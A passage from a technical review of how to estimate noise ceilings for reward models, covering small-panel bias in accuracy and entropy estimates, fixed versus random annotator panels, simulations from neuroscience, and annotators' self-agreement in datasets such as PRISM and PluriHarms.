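They also derived a limit on the bias that depends only on m and a known upper bound on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best existing model. For a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, which an image classifier could sort into two groups with 0.05% error, this limit is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 from Ishida and colleagues' earlier work. For preference data with five votes per pair and a best model that is wrong 30% of the time, the newer limit rises to 0.56, which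 is useless because the Bayes error can't exceed 0.5.

To correct the bias, Ishida and colleagues suggest averaging the votes for the response that the population majority doesn't prefer. This avoids taking a minimum, so the errors cancel. But it requires knowing which response the majority prefers, and on contested pairs a small panel can't show that. Using a reward model's guess instead gives only that model's error rate.

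### Plug-in ceilings in practice

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. It divides the larger vote count by five and reports the average, 0.741, as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four. But this formula includes the rater's own vote in the majority. On a 3–2 split, it gives 0.6. If the rater's vote is left out, the three raters on the winning side are each compared with a 2–2 tie, and the two on the losing side each disagree with a 3–1 majority. If ties count as half right, the accuracy is 0.3.

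Five raters who flipped coins would average 0.69 on the formula, so much of the 0.741 could be due to chance. If every pair had the same underlying split, 0.741 would correspond to a split of about 69 to 31. A perfect model would then match a new rater 69% of the time and the majority of a five-person panel 82% of the time. *TASTE* describes any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect and probably caused by leaked validation data or a misaligned ground truth. By this calculation, however, a good model could exceed 0.78 when predicting the panel's majority without either problem.

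Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *SpeechCritic*, where they rightly treat listeners' agreement with the panel majority as a reference for the reliability of the labels, not as an upper bound for models. They collected three votes on each comparison of two speech recordings, and a random panel member matched the majority 85.8% of the time. That majority again includes the listener's own vote. The figure implies that two listeners agreed about 72% of the time, so a perfect model could predict a new listener's vote at most 83% of the time. The ceiling for predicting a panel's majority could be anywhere from 72% to 92%.

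With more votes, one can put lower and upper bounds on the ceiling, as Nili and colleagues do for correlations. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), 60 people chose between two labels for computer-generated images, with ten votes on each of 1,008 images. The majority of the other nine voters matched a participant's choice 85.9% of the time, which is the lower bound. The majority of all ten, including the participant, matched it 88.1% of the time, which is the upper bound and the same as the plug-in estimate. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling must lie between these two figures. Two participants agreed on an image 81.3% of the time, which alone would only place the ceiling roughly between 81% and 90%.

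Estimating a ceiling from the same votes that serve as test labels also lets chance patterns in those votes affect both. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. If the classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, this counts as a warning, not as superhuman performance. The ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked, or the two figures may come from different protocols. However, splitting a panel of five leaves only three votes for estimating the ceiling, so the small-panel bias remains unless it is corrected separately.

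### What two votes per item can settle

Some quantities need no correction. The share of items on which two randomly chosen annotators agree is an unbiased estimate of a, even with only two votes per item. The same estimate gives the lowest possible mean squared error for predicted probabilities, (1 − a)/2. With balanced labels, the correlation between two votes is 2a − 1, which is the reliability of a single vote. This correlation is the binary counterpart of the signal variance that Schoppe and colleagues calculate from repeated recordings.

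These quantities can be estimated without bias because they involve only p and p². The probability of any outcome of n votes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so n votes can give unbiased estimates only of such polynomials. The accuracy ceiling has a kink at p = 0.5 and entropy expands into an infinite series, so neither is a polynomial, and no finite panel can give an unbiased estimate of either for every value of p.

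No formula can determine the accuracy ceiling from only two or three votes per item. The mixed dataset and a dataset in which every item splits about 85 to 15 both have an agreement of 0.75, but their accuracy ceilings are 0.75 and 0.85. With two votes per item and shuffled labels, they produce the same proportions of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. A third vote makes the estimate of agreement more precise but still doesn't distinguish them, because the chance that three votes are unanimous, 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the chance that two agree, 1 − 2p(1 − p), both depend only on p(1 − p). With four votes the datasets differ, since 56% of items would be unanimous in the mixed dataset and 53% in the other. That difference would be twice its standard error with about a thousand items.

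Fortunately, agreement says more about the available information than about accuracy. The information on a single item, 1 − H(p), rises from 0 to 1 as d² does, along a curve that bends only slightly upwards. With balanced labels, this gives

1 − H(0.5 + 0.5√(2a − 1)) ≤ available information ≤ 2a − 1.

| Agreement | Accuracy ceiling | Available information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
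| 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

This range, also derived here, is never wider than about 0.11 bits. Two votes per item on a large dataset are therefore enough for a useful estimate of the available information, if the annotators are a random sample and vote independently.

### Using scores instead of repeated votes

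Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair. Ushio and colleagues show how to estimate the Bayes error from such data if each item also has a score related to p. They use *isotonic calibration* to find the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the votes, then average min(p, 1 − p) over the fitted probabilities. With enough items, the estimate approaches the true value, as long as the scores rank the items in order of p.

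A perfectly calibrated model can still give the wrong Bayes error. If judges unanimously prefer A on half of all items and B on the other half, a model that gives A a probability of 0.5 on every item is perfectly calibrated, because A wins half the time. But its probabilities give a Bayes error of 0.5, when the true value is 0.

To detect information that a reward model has lost, the scores used to estimate the ceiling have to come from a source other than that model. A reward model that has lost information ranks some items wrongly. With enough data, isotonic calibration of its scores would give the best accuracy that anyone could reach from those scores, so the lost information would look like disagreement between annotators. Scores from another source still give only a lower bound on the ceiling if they miss something that matters to people.

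Ishida and colleagues' analysis of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same limitation. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This is the lowest error possible for someone who sees only the average score. Someone who also read the reviews might predict the decisions better.

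The votes used to estimate a ceiling must also come from the same population, under the same conditions, as those used to test the model. In Ishida and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier appeared to beat the Bayes error on a standard set of photographs. Overfitting to the test images didn't fully explain this, because it also happened on a fresh set. It probably happened because the people whose votes went into the estimate saw the photographs at very low resolution, while the original labels came largely from searches for full-size images. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the same people's votes, the classifier's error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error. A reward model tested on experts' choices could similarly appear to beat a ceiling estimated from crowd workers' choices.

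### Correcting estimates of entropy

Plug-in estimates of entropy are biased as well. If annotators are evenly split on an item, three votes give an average estimated entropy of 0.69 bits instead of 1, so annotators who choose at random appear to provide 0.31 bits of information.

The best-known correction, which the psychologist George Miller published in 1955, adds about 0.72/n bits to the entropy of a two-way choice with n votes. It is an approximation for large n, and with three votes it adds 0.24 bits to every item, including unanimous ones whose true entropy is 0. Another approach is to calculate the information with different numbers of votes and extrapolate to an infinite number, as Panzeri and Treves did for neural recordings, according to Schoppe and colleagues. The simplest version is to plot the estimates for two and three votes against 1/n and extend a straight line through them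 to 1/n = 0.

| Available information (bits) | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Plug-in, three votes | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| With Miller's correction | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Extrapolated from two and three votes | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Range implied by agreement | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

Both corrections remove most of the bias here. But with three votes and shuffled labels, each computes a single number from the agreement rate alone, so different datasets with the same agreement rate would get the same number. Reporting the range shows this uncertainty. Narrowing the range requires at least four votes on some items.

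## Simulations of ceiling estimates when annotators differ from one another

In a simulation, researchers choose the signal and the noise, so they can calculate the true noise ceiling and measure how far each estimate is from it. They can't do this with real judgements, because the true ceiling is unknown. Simulations are most useful when annotators have different tastes, because this violates the assumption, used to derive the ceiling, that every repeat contains the same signal.

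Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they combine recordings from different people's brains. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues derive how five common estimators behave in this situation and test the results on synthetic data.

### A signal that people weight differently

Maier and colleagues assume that a stimulus, such as a film, evokes a set of *latent signals* that all viewers' brains have in common. A recording from one point in the brain is then a weighted sum:

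recording = constant + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + noise.

The latent signals φ change during the film. The weights w give each signal's strength at a given point in the brain during a given repeat. Noise is whatever would change if the same person saw the same film again under the same conditions.

In the *homogeneous regime*, the weights are the same in every repeat. In the *heterogeneous regime*, they vary, usually because each repeat comes from a different person. They can also vary within one person, for example because an image looks familiar the second time.

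The same equation can describe ratings of a language model's responses. The constant is the annotator's severity, the latent signals are qualities such as accuracy or warmth, and the weights are how much the annotator cares about each quality. Differences in weights produce the annotator-specific component, and the noise is occasion noise. Applying the equation to ratings is an inference, because Maier and colleagues studied only brain recordings.

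For a model tested against the average of n repeats, they derive

true ceiling = √( M / (M + O/n) ).

M is the variance of the signal that remains after averaging the weights of the people in the study, and O is the variance of the noise. The across-trial variance method, which estimates the noise from the spread among repeats, instead gives

estimate = √( (M − V/(n − 1)) / (M + O/n) ),

where V is the variance of the weights between repeats, added up over the latent signals. Both formulas assume a large number of stimuli. In the homogeneous regime, V is 0 and the estimate is correct. In the heterogeneous regime, the estimate is too low, because the method counts as signal only what different repeats have in common. The average also reflects the particular weights of the people who took part, and a model can learn to predict their effect.

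### Testing the estimators

Maier and colleagues generated synthetic recordings for a 10-by-10 grid. Each latent signal was strongest at one place on the grid and faded with distance. That place stayed the same across repeats in the homogeneous simulations, but in the heterogeneous ones it moved at random by up to five grid steps in each direction from one repeat to the next. They then added independent noise to each repeat.

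They chose the settings to imitate three real datasets:

- In the first, one person saw 100 images 12 times each during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow.
- In the second, one person saw 200 images 80 times each while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (EEG).
- In the third, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* during fMRI.

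They simulated the first two as homogeneous and the third as heterogeneous, and compared five estimators. Across-trial variance and split-half reliability estimate the ceiling for predicting an average. The other three estimate the ceiling for predicting a single repeat. *Leave-one-out correlation* corresponds to the lower bound that Nili and colleagues use. *Trial-to-mean correlation*, which includes the repeat itself in the average, corresponds to their upper bound. *Leave-one-out prediction* trains a linear model to predict one repeat from all the recording points in the others, then extrapolates to an infinite number of repeats.

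| Estimator | Same weights in every repeat | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Across-trial variance | Correct | Too low, with a gap that shrinks as 1/n |
| Split-half reliability | Correct if all repeats are equally noisy | Too low by almost the same amount |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Too low, but approaches the truth | Too low even with unlimited repeats |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Usually too high, but approaches the truth | Too high with few repeats, too low with many |
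| Leave-one-out prediction | Too low | Too low in practice, though it could reach the truth with enough data |

In the simulations of *Sherlock*, trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more repeats, so it is not a safe upper bound. Leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below the true ceiling. Its extrapolation assumes that the curve flattens quickly and does not account for the errors of a linear model with too many inputs and too few stimuli. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why brain models often score above ceilings estimated this way.

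The estimates from the real recordings changed with the number of repeats much as the estimates from synthetic data did. This is only a qualitative check, because many combinations of settings produce the same curves with different true ceilings. For an average over people, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial estimate and 1.

Even in the homogeneous regime, ceiling estimates from across-trial variance and split-half reliability were too high when the signal was weak and there were few repeats. In those cases, the estimated signal variance is sometimes negative by chance. Researchers set negative values to zero but keep the values that are too high by chance, which raises the average. Averaging ceilings estimated separately for many small categories of a preference dataset could cause the same bias.

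The estimated ceiling for a small panel also depends on how it is calculated. Maier and colleagues prefer across-trial variance to split-half reliability when the number of repeats is odd, as it is in panels of three or five. The variance between repeats has to use a divisor of n − 1. A divisor of n would raise the estimated ceiling for three annotators in the running example from 0.75 to 0.84.

They also subtract each repeat's mean before calculating the spread. If the same annotators judge every response, this keeps differences in severity, such as those Sadab and Sakhawat found, from counting as noise. A severe annotator lowers every average by the same amount, which doesn't affect correlations. But if each response has different annotators, some responses get harsher judges than others, and differences in severity are a real source of noise.

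### Two definitions of the true ceiling

An earlier set of simulations seems to contradict these results. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, simulated an experiment with 168 stimuli in six sessions of scanning, or runs, and repeated each simulation 100 times. They tried four kinds of noise:

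- noise that was independent from moment to moment
- noise that carried over from one moment to the next
- noise that was stronger in a random 5% of the scans
- noise that carried over, combined with responses that themselves changed from run to run.

In the last scenario, the brain's response to a stimulus was the sum of a part common to all runs and a part that differed between runs. This resembles the heterogeneous regime, yet split-half reliability and an estimator based on the variance between runs both matched the true ceiling on average, though split-half reliability varied more from one simulation to the next. Three other estimators inferred the noise from fluctuations within runs, so they did not capture the changes between runs and overestimated the ceiling.

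The two studies reach different conclusions because they define the true ceiling differently. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues treat changes between runs, such as those caused by fatigue, as variation that no model of the stimulus can predict. Maier and colleagues count whatever is reproducible for a given person and situation as signal, because researchers usually fit a brain model to each person separately. The same estimate can therefore be correct under one definition and too low under the other.

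### Fixed and random panels

For annotators, the choice between these definitions depends on whose judgements the reward model should predict. A *fixed panel* consists of the same people for every response, and the model should predict those people's judgements. If the goal is instead to predict the judgements of a larger population, the annotators are a *random panel* sampled from it. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its essay raters as random because its conclusions should hold beyond the raters in the study.

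Suppose the same five annotators from the running example judge every response in both training and testing. Their average taste, with a variance of 0.06, then counts as signal along with the shared component, so the ceiling is √(0.36/0.44) = 0.90, the same as for a model given the tastes of everyone on a random panel. With a fixed panel, the model doesn't need the annotators' identities, because their average taste depends only on the text.

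The usual estimators still return 0.83. In the formula of Maier and colleagues, M is 0.36 and V/(n − 1) averages 0.06, which leaves an estimated signal of 0.30. This estimate omits the average of the five annotators' tastes because no two annotators share a taste. So 0.83 is right for a random panel of five but too low for this fixed panel.

| Annotators | Usual estimate (right for a random panel) | True ceiling for a fixed panel |
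|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A model that scored 0.88 against the fixed panel would appear to beat the random-panel ceiling when it had only learned that panel's preferences. The reward model that correlates at 0.60 has captured 53% of the explainable variance if the panel is treated as random, and 44% if it is treated as fixed.

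Learning a fixed panel's tastes also makes a model worse at predicting other people's judgments. A model that perfectly predicted the repeatable part of the fixed panel's average would reach 0.90 against that panel. Against a new random panel of five it would reach only 0.75, below the 0.83 of a model that had learned just the shared component. Developers therefore have to name the target population before they can choose the right ceiling. The random-panel ceiling suits a dataset such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has thousands of annotators, while a fixed-panel ceiling makes more sense for a small in-house team whose standards the model is supposed to follow.

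In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, three annotators judged emoji summaries by several language models. Leaving out either of two annotators changed which model ranked first, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last depending on who remained. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated annotators and sentences as random samples, the reliability of the models' average scores was only 0.34. The ranking describes those three annotators' judgments, but it is weak evidence of what other Bangla speakers would think.

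A study also needs more annotators when it treats them as random. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared statistical tests that account for each rater's habits across items with tests that don't. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters for one error measure rose from 40 to 100 when the test accounted for these habits. By the same logic, a margin of error for a random-panel ceiling should reflect the choice of annotators as well as the choice of items.

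Sampling more people doesn't help if they all come from an unrepresentative pool. *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicts how much fear people feel when they look at pictures, recalculates its ceiling with random subsets of 9 to 74 participants. If the ceiling levels off, adding similar participants would change it little, but a different population could still have a different ceiling. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), simulated annotators labelled objects in images according to one of two conventions. Consensus was lower when the conventions were mixed than when all annotators followed the same one. A company that trains all its annotators in one convention could get a high ceiling that doesn't apply to its users.

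### Predicting one annotator at a time

The target also matters when models are tested against single annotators. If a reward model gives each response one score regardless of who is judging, its ceiling in the running example is still 0.55, and the bounds of 0.44 and 0.66 for a panel of five remain valid. Maier and colleagues note that the bias they found does not affect methods that make one prediction for everyone.

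An annotator-aware model can also predict each person's taste, so its ceiling is √0.60 = 0.77. With five annotators, both estimates are below that. Trial-to-mean correlation is already too low with three annotators, at 0.73, and falls towards 0.55 as more are added.

Leave-one-out prediction can do better when several annotators share a taste, because it can give more weight to those who resemble the person being predicted. Suppose the population in the running example consists of two equally large camps with opposite tastes. Ratings then correlate at 0.60 within a camp and at 0 between camps, which still averages 0.30. In a panel with three annotators from one camp and two from the other, the ratings of each of the three correlate at 0.47 with the plain average of the other four annotators. A prediction based only on the other two from the same camp reaches 0.67, much closer to the true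 ceiling of 0.77. This assumes there are enough items to identify who resembles whom. The method has no such advantage if everyone's tastes are unrelated.

### When judges make the same errors

Noise that repeats share counts as signal, as happens when annotators all misread the same instruction. Maier and colleagues point out that this shared noise inflates all five estimators. In brain recordings, it can come from slow drifts during a scan. Changes in heart rate at exciting moments of a film are different, because they recur whenever people see the film, and a model could in principle predict them.

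Ratings can have correlated noise even when the instructions are clear. If all five annotators rate the responses in the same order, they may all overrate a response that follows a terrible one. A reward model that is given only the response can't predict this. Suppose that a quarter of the occasion noise in the running example, a variance of 0.10, is shared. Averaging no longer reduces that part, so the variance of the average rises from 0.44 to 0.52. The estimated signal rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the estimated ceiling from 0.83 to 0.88. But the true ceiling for a random panel falls to √(0.30/0.52) = 0.76, and even for the fixed panel it is only 0.83, so the usual estimate is too high for both. Showing each annotator the responses in a different random order would remove this particular problem.

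### Reporting an interval

When researchers have only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues advise them to report a model's relative performance as an interval. The lower end is the raw correlation, which would be right if the data contained no noise. The upper end is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling's lower bound, capped at 1.

For the reward model tested against the fixed panel of five, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.60/0.83 = 0.73, which includes the correct value, 0.60/0.90 = 0.66. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between a system's judgments of how safe streets look and average human ratings. The estimated ceiling was 0.74, with about seven ratings per image. Treating that ceiling as a lower bound would give an interval from 0.25 to 0.34, and the system did poorly at either end of that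 interval.

The interval allows for differences between people but not for sampling error, and it fails if the judges' errors are correlated. In the example with the shared order, its upper end would be 0.60/0.88 = 0.68, below the correct value of 0.72 for the fixed panel. For a random panel with independent errors, the usual estimate is more than a lower bound, so a single figure with a margin of error is more informative than the interval.

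Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recommend publishing the raw score and the ceiling as well as any ratio of the two. A correlation of 0.1 with a ceiling of 0.2 gives the same ratio as a correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8, although the second result is much stronger evidence that the model predicts anything. They also found that a model with exactly the right features, trained with ridge regression (which keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting), stayed below the ceiling even with ten times as many training stimuli. A reward model can therefore fall short of the ceiling partly because of its training data or training method, even if its architecture could represent everything that matters to people.

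### From recordings to choices

Neither Maier and colleagues nor Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated choices between two responses. Maier and colleagues' formulas allow the amount of noise to depend on the signal, as it does for votes, which vary most when the annotator is undecided. Their results for correlations should therefore also apply to votes coded as 0 and 1, but they did not test this or study ceilings for accuracy or bits.

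Each of their synthetic repeats also covers all the stimuli, while most annotators judge only a small part of a preference dataset. The weights varied around a common average, so the simulations did not include groups with opposite preferences, such as those Higashi found for abstract and figurative art. The formulas still give the direction of the error when such groups exist, but the size of the error in the simulations does not indicate its size for preference data.

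The distinction between fixed and random panels carries over to accuracy. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every item, a perfect model matches the majority of a random panel of five 90% of the time. If the same five people judge every item and each would always repeat their vote, the majority depends only on the text, and a perfect model could match it every time. If all the disagreement is occasion noise, the ceiling stays at 90%. One vote per person on each item cannot distinguish these extremes, so finding where a fixed panel lies between them requires asking the same people again.

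## What repeated judgements by the same annotator reveal

If many people rate the same responses once and any two of them correlate at 0.30, as in the running example, the shared component accounts for 0.30 of the variance. The other 0.70 is personal taste and occasion noise, and the ratings are equally consistent with any mixture of the two. If it were all taste, everyone would give the same ratings a week later, and a model given each person's taste could match them exactly. If it were all noise, information about the person wouldn't help, and the model's correlation with that person's ratings could be at most √0.30 ≈ 0.55, the same as for a model given only the text.

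Asking the same people to rate the same responses again separates personal taste from occasion noise, because taste persists between rounds and the noise does not. In the example, one person's two rounds correlate at 0.60. Subtracting the 0.30 shared across annotators leaves 0.30 for taste, and the remaining 0.40 is noise. A model that fully captured an annotator's taste could reach a correlation of √0.60 ≈ 0.77 with a single judgement, which is the *personal ceiling*.

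| Ceiling for predicting one judgement | Given only the text | With full knowledge of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a rating | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy on a choice between two responses | 68% | 78% |
| Available information per choice (bits) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The figures for choices assume normally distributed components, as before. In this example, knowing the annotator adds 10 points of accuracy but more than doubles the available information.

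Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. According to a survey cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, report how well annotators agree with themselves. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the same paper measured this either, although one called it "low-hanging fruit".

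Other evidence can rule out some kinds of noise. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people label each online post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlight the words that led to their choice. They looked at posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. This makes careless reading a poor explanation for most of these disagreements. But a person can weigh the same insult differently on different days, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that they cannot separate real differences in threshold from noise with only three annotators per post.

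### Items, annotators and occasions

*Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and other educational psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this calculation to several sources of variation at once. In a fully crossed design, where every annotator judges every item on every occasion, the variance splits into seven parts.

| Source of variation | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
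| Item | Most people like this response | Shared component |
| Annotator | One person always rates harshly | Annotator-specific (level noise) |
| Annotator × item | One person dislikes this response every time | Annotator-specific (pattern noise) |
| Occasion | Everyone rates higher in the second session | Occasion noise |
| Annotator × occasion | One person is in a generous mood that day | Occasion noise |
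| Item × occasion | A news story changes how everyone sees this response | Occasion noise |
| All three together, and error | One person misreads this response once | Occasion noise |

When someone compares two responses in the same session, the parts of their ratings that don't involve the item cancel out. Correlations can separate most of the remaining parts. Two people's ratings of the same item share only the item part if they come from different sessions. If they come from the same session, they also share the item × occasion part, so agreement within a session overstates the shared component if something temporary affects everyone.

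In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 texts. Their second-round scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but less strongly with their own earlier scores (0.58 in one case). If annotators differed only in stable taste and independent noise, neither would agree more with the other than with their own earlier scores. Both had apparently changed their view of the task in a similar way. First-round correlations between annotators were all below 0.25, so the two rounds would have given very different noise ceilings.

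Some of that rise may be an artefact of how the texts were selected. They fell into three groups, in which annotators initially differed by under 3 points, about 25 points and over 50 points. Texts picked for very large disagreements usually show smaller ones when judged again, because chance contributed to the original gap.

Studies of taste in faces and art use the crossed design more often. Leder and colleagues collected ratings in two sessions a week apart. One session alone would have shown only that 84% of the variance in ratings of abstract art was not shared between people. The second session showed that most of this variance was stable taste. Their variance shares imply that the ceiling for predicting one rating of an artwork is 0.40 without knowing the person and 0.87 with full knowledge of their taste. For faces, the two ceilings are 0.67 and 0.90.

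Psychologists also report private taste as a share of the repeatable variance, a measure that Johannes Hönekopp introduced in 2006 as the *beholder index*. He found private and shared taste about equally strong in judgements of facial attractiveness, which would give an index near 50%, as in the running example. The figures from Leder and colleagues give 44% for faces and 79% for abstract art. No comparable estimate seems to exist for language-model responses.

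The variance shares also help with planning. Suppose a developer can afford ten judgements per response and wants to measure the shared component. If ten annotators judge each response once, the variance of the average is 0.30 + 0.70/10 = 0.37, and the ceiling is 0.90. If five annotators judge it twice, the variance is 0.30 + 0.30/5 + 0.40/10 = 0.40, and the ceiling falls to 0.87, because repeats reduce occasion noise but not the variance from individual tastes. It therefore makes sense to retest people on a sample of the items and spend the rest of the budget on more annotators.

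### How well people agree with themselves

The most relevant figure for preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten participants agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time after three days. The accuracy limits derived above from agreement between annotators also apply to self-agreement. With 68% self-agreement, even a model that knew the participants' tastes perfectly could predict only between 68% and 80% of their choices. If the components are normally distributed, the ceiling is about 76%, slightly below the 78% in the running example. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but an annotator-aware model that scored 75% on their choices might have little room to improve.

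Annotators look more consistent with themselves in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people to rate the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale. It repeated some pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was much lower for similarity of meaning (0.33) than of form (0.61), so annotators may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

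A difference of one point can be large on a five-point scale. Two ratings drawn uniformly at random are within one point of each other 52% of the time. The variance from occasion noise equals half the average squared difference between repeats. If the ratings have a variance of 1 and every repeat differs from the first rating by one point, noise makes up half the variance. If only a quarter of the repeats differ by one point and the rest match, it makes up an eighth. A correlation between the two rounds would therefore be more informative than the largest difference.

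More factual tasks may give higher self-agreement. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person assigned topics to news articles twice without seeing their earlier labels, and reached an alpha of about 0.80. GPT-4o reached 0.93 on the same test. This makes GPT-4o more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge can repeat its mistakes.

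*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of repetition by inviting back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four language models at once, then judged the four conversations twice, by ranking them and by rating each from 0 to 100. The top-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. When GPT-4o read the same conversations and played the part of the participant, it picked the same favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

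Kirk and colleagues treat 68.8% as the ceiling for GPT-4o, which again leaves out the square root, even though a perfect model of the participant would have no noise of its own. Participants also gave the ranking and the rating only minutes apart, so a passing mood could affect both and look like a stable preference. But answering in two formats can add noise that a true repeat would not have. GPT-4o did badly by any of these standards, but a better simulator could exceed 68.8% without superhuman insight.

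### When a judgement may not express a preference

A low correlation between repeats shows that judgements are unpredictable but doesn't explain why. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to distinguish four types of response:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway. They would exclude these or give them less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or context. They would improve the questions and interpret the answers cautiously.
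- A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure in the task, for example when someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response. They would fix the task or screen annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects a person's values or tastes, although these may still be unsettled. They would use these for training.

They looked for signs of the first three types in two datasets. One was PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), which was built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated each response with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of ratings by the same person on nearly the same prompt, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They report 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 candidates, or 20%.

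This overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the search matched prompts but not necessarily responses. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses. Most of the rest compared different responses to the same prompt, and people express a preference by scoring those differently. A robustness check on a larger pool of pairs points to the same problem, since the share of inconsistent pairs stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts had to be loosely similar or identical. If the measure captured unstable opinions about the same content, that share should fall as the content becomes more alike.

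Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read these and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so this result is nearly true by definition. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how often people change their minds about identical responses, because they selected only cases that differed by 15 points or more.

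In some of these cases, the participant may have given both scores on the same occasion. From the second message onwards, PRISM participants saw two responses from the same model together, and the whole study took 70 minutes on average. One participant thanked a model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies that mentioned tips on investing money. Because the reply was so specific, both copies probably appeared on one screen. The participant may have rated one copy and paid little attention to the other, in which case the different scores would be weak evidence about how stable their taste is.

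### Sensitivity to wording

The second dataset was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In 17% of the 281 comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points, and in 71% they differed by 15 or less.

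Large differences occurred in 5% of comparisons for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for a pair of requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. On average, annotators rated one version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other. A difference that annotators have in common is part of the shared component, because a model given the text could learn it, whether or not it should. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, the average ratings were almost equal, but the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 22% of comparisons, which looks more like taste or occasion noise.

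In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse. In 8% of comparisons, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to non-attitudes but concede that unusual values could also explain it. A retest could help distinguish these explanations, because someone with unusual values should give a similar answer again.

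Neither dataset can provide the full variance split. In PRISM, no two people rated the same item, so exact repeats could at best reveal the sum of the shared component and taste. In PluriHarms, many people rated the same prompts but nobody rated the same prompt twice, so taste cannot be separated from occasion noise.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

The most striking claim in the abstract by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of *PluriHarms* prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Here, inconsistency has a different meaning again. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

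inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected for random sets of that annotator's ratings.

They then compared annotators below and above the median ratio.

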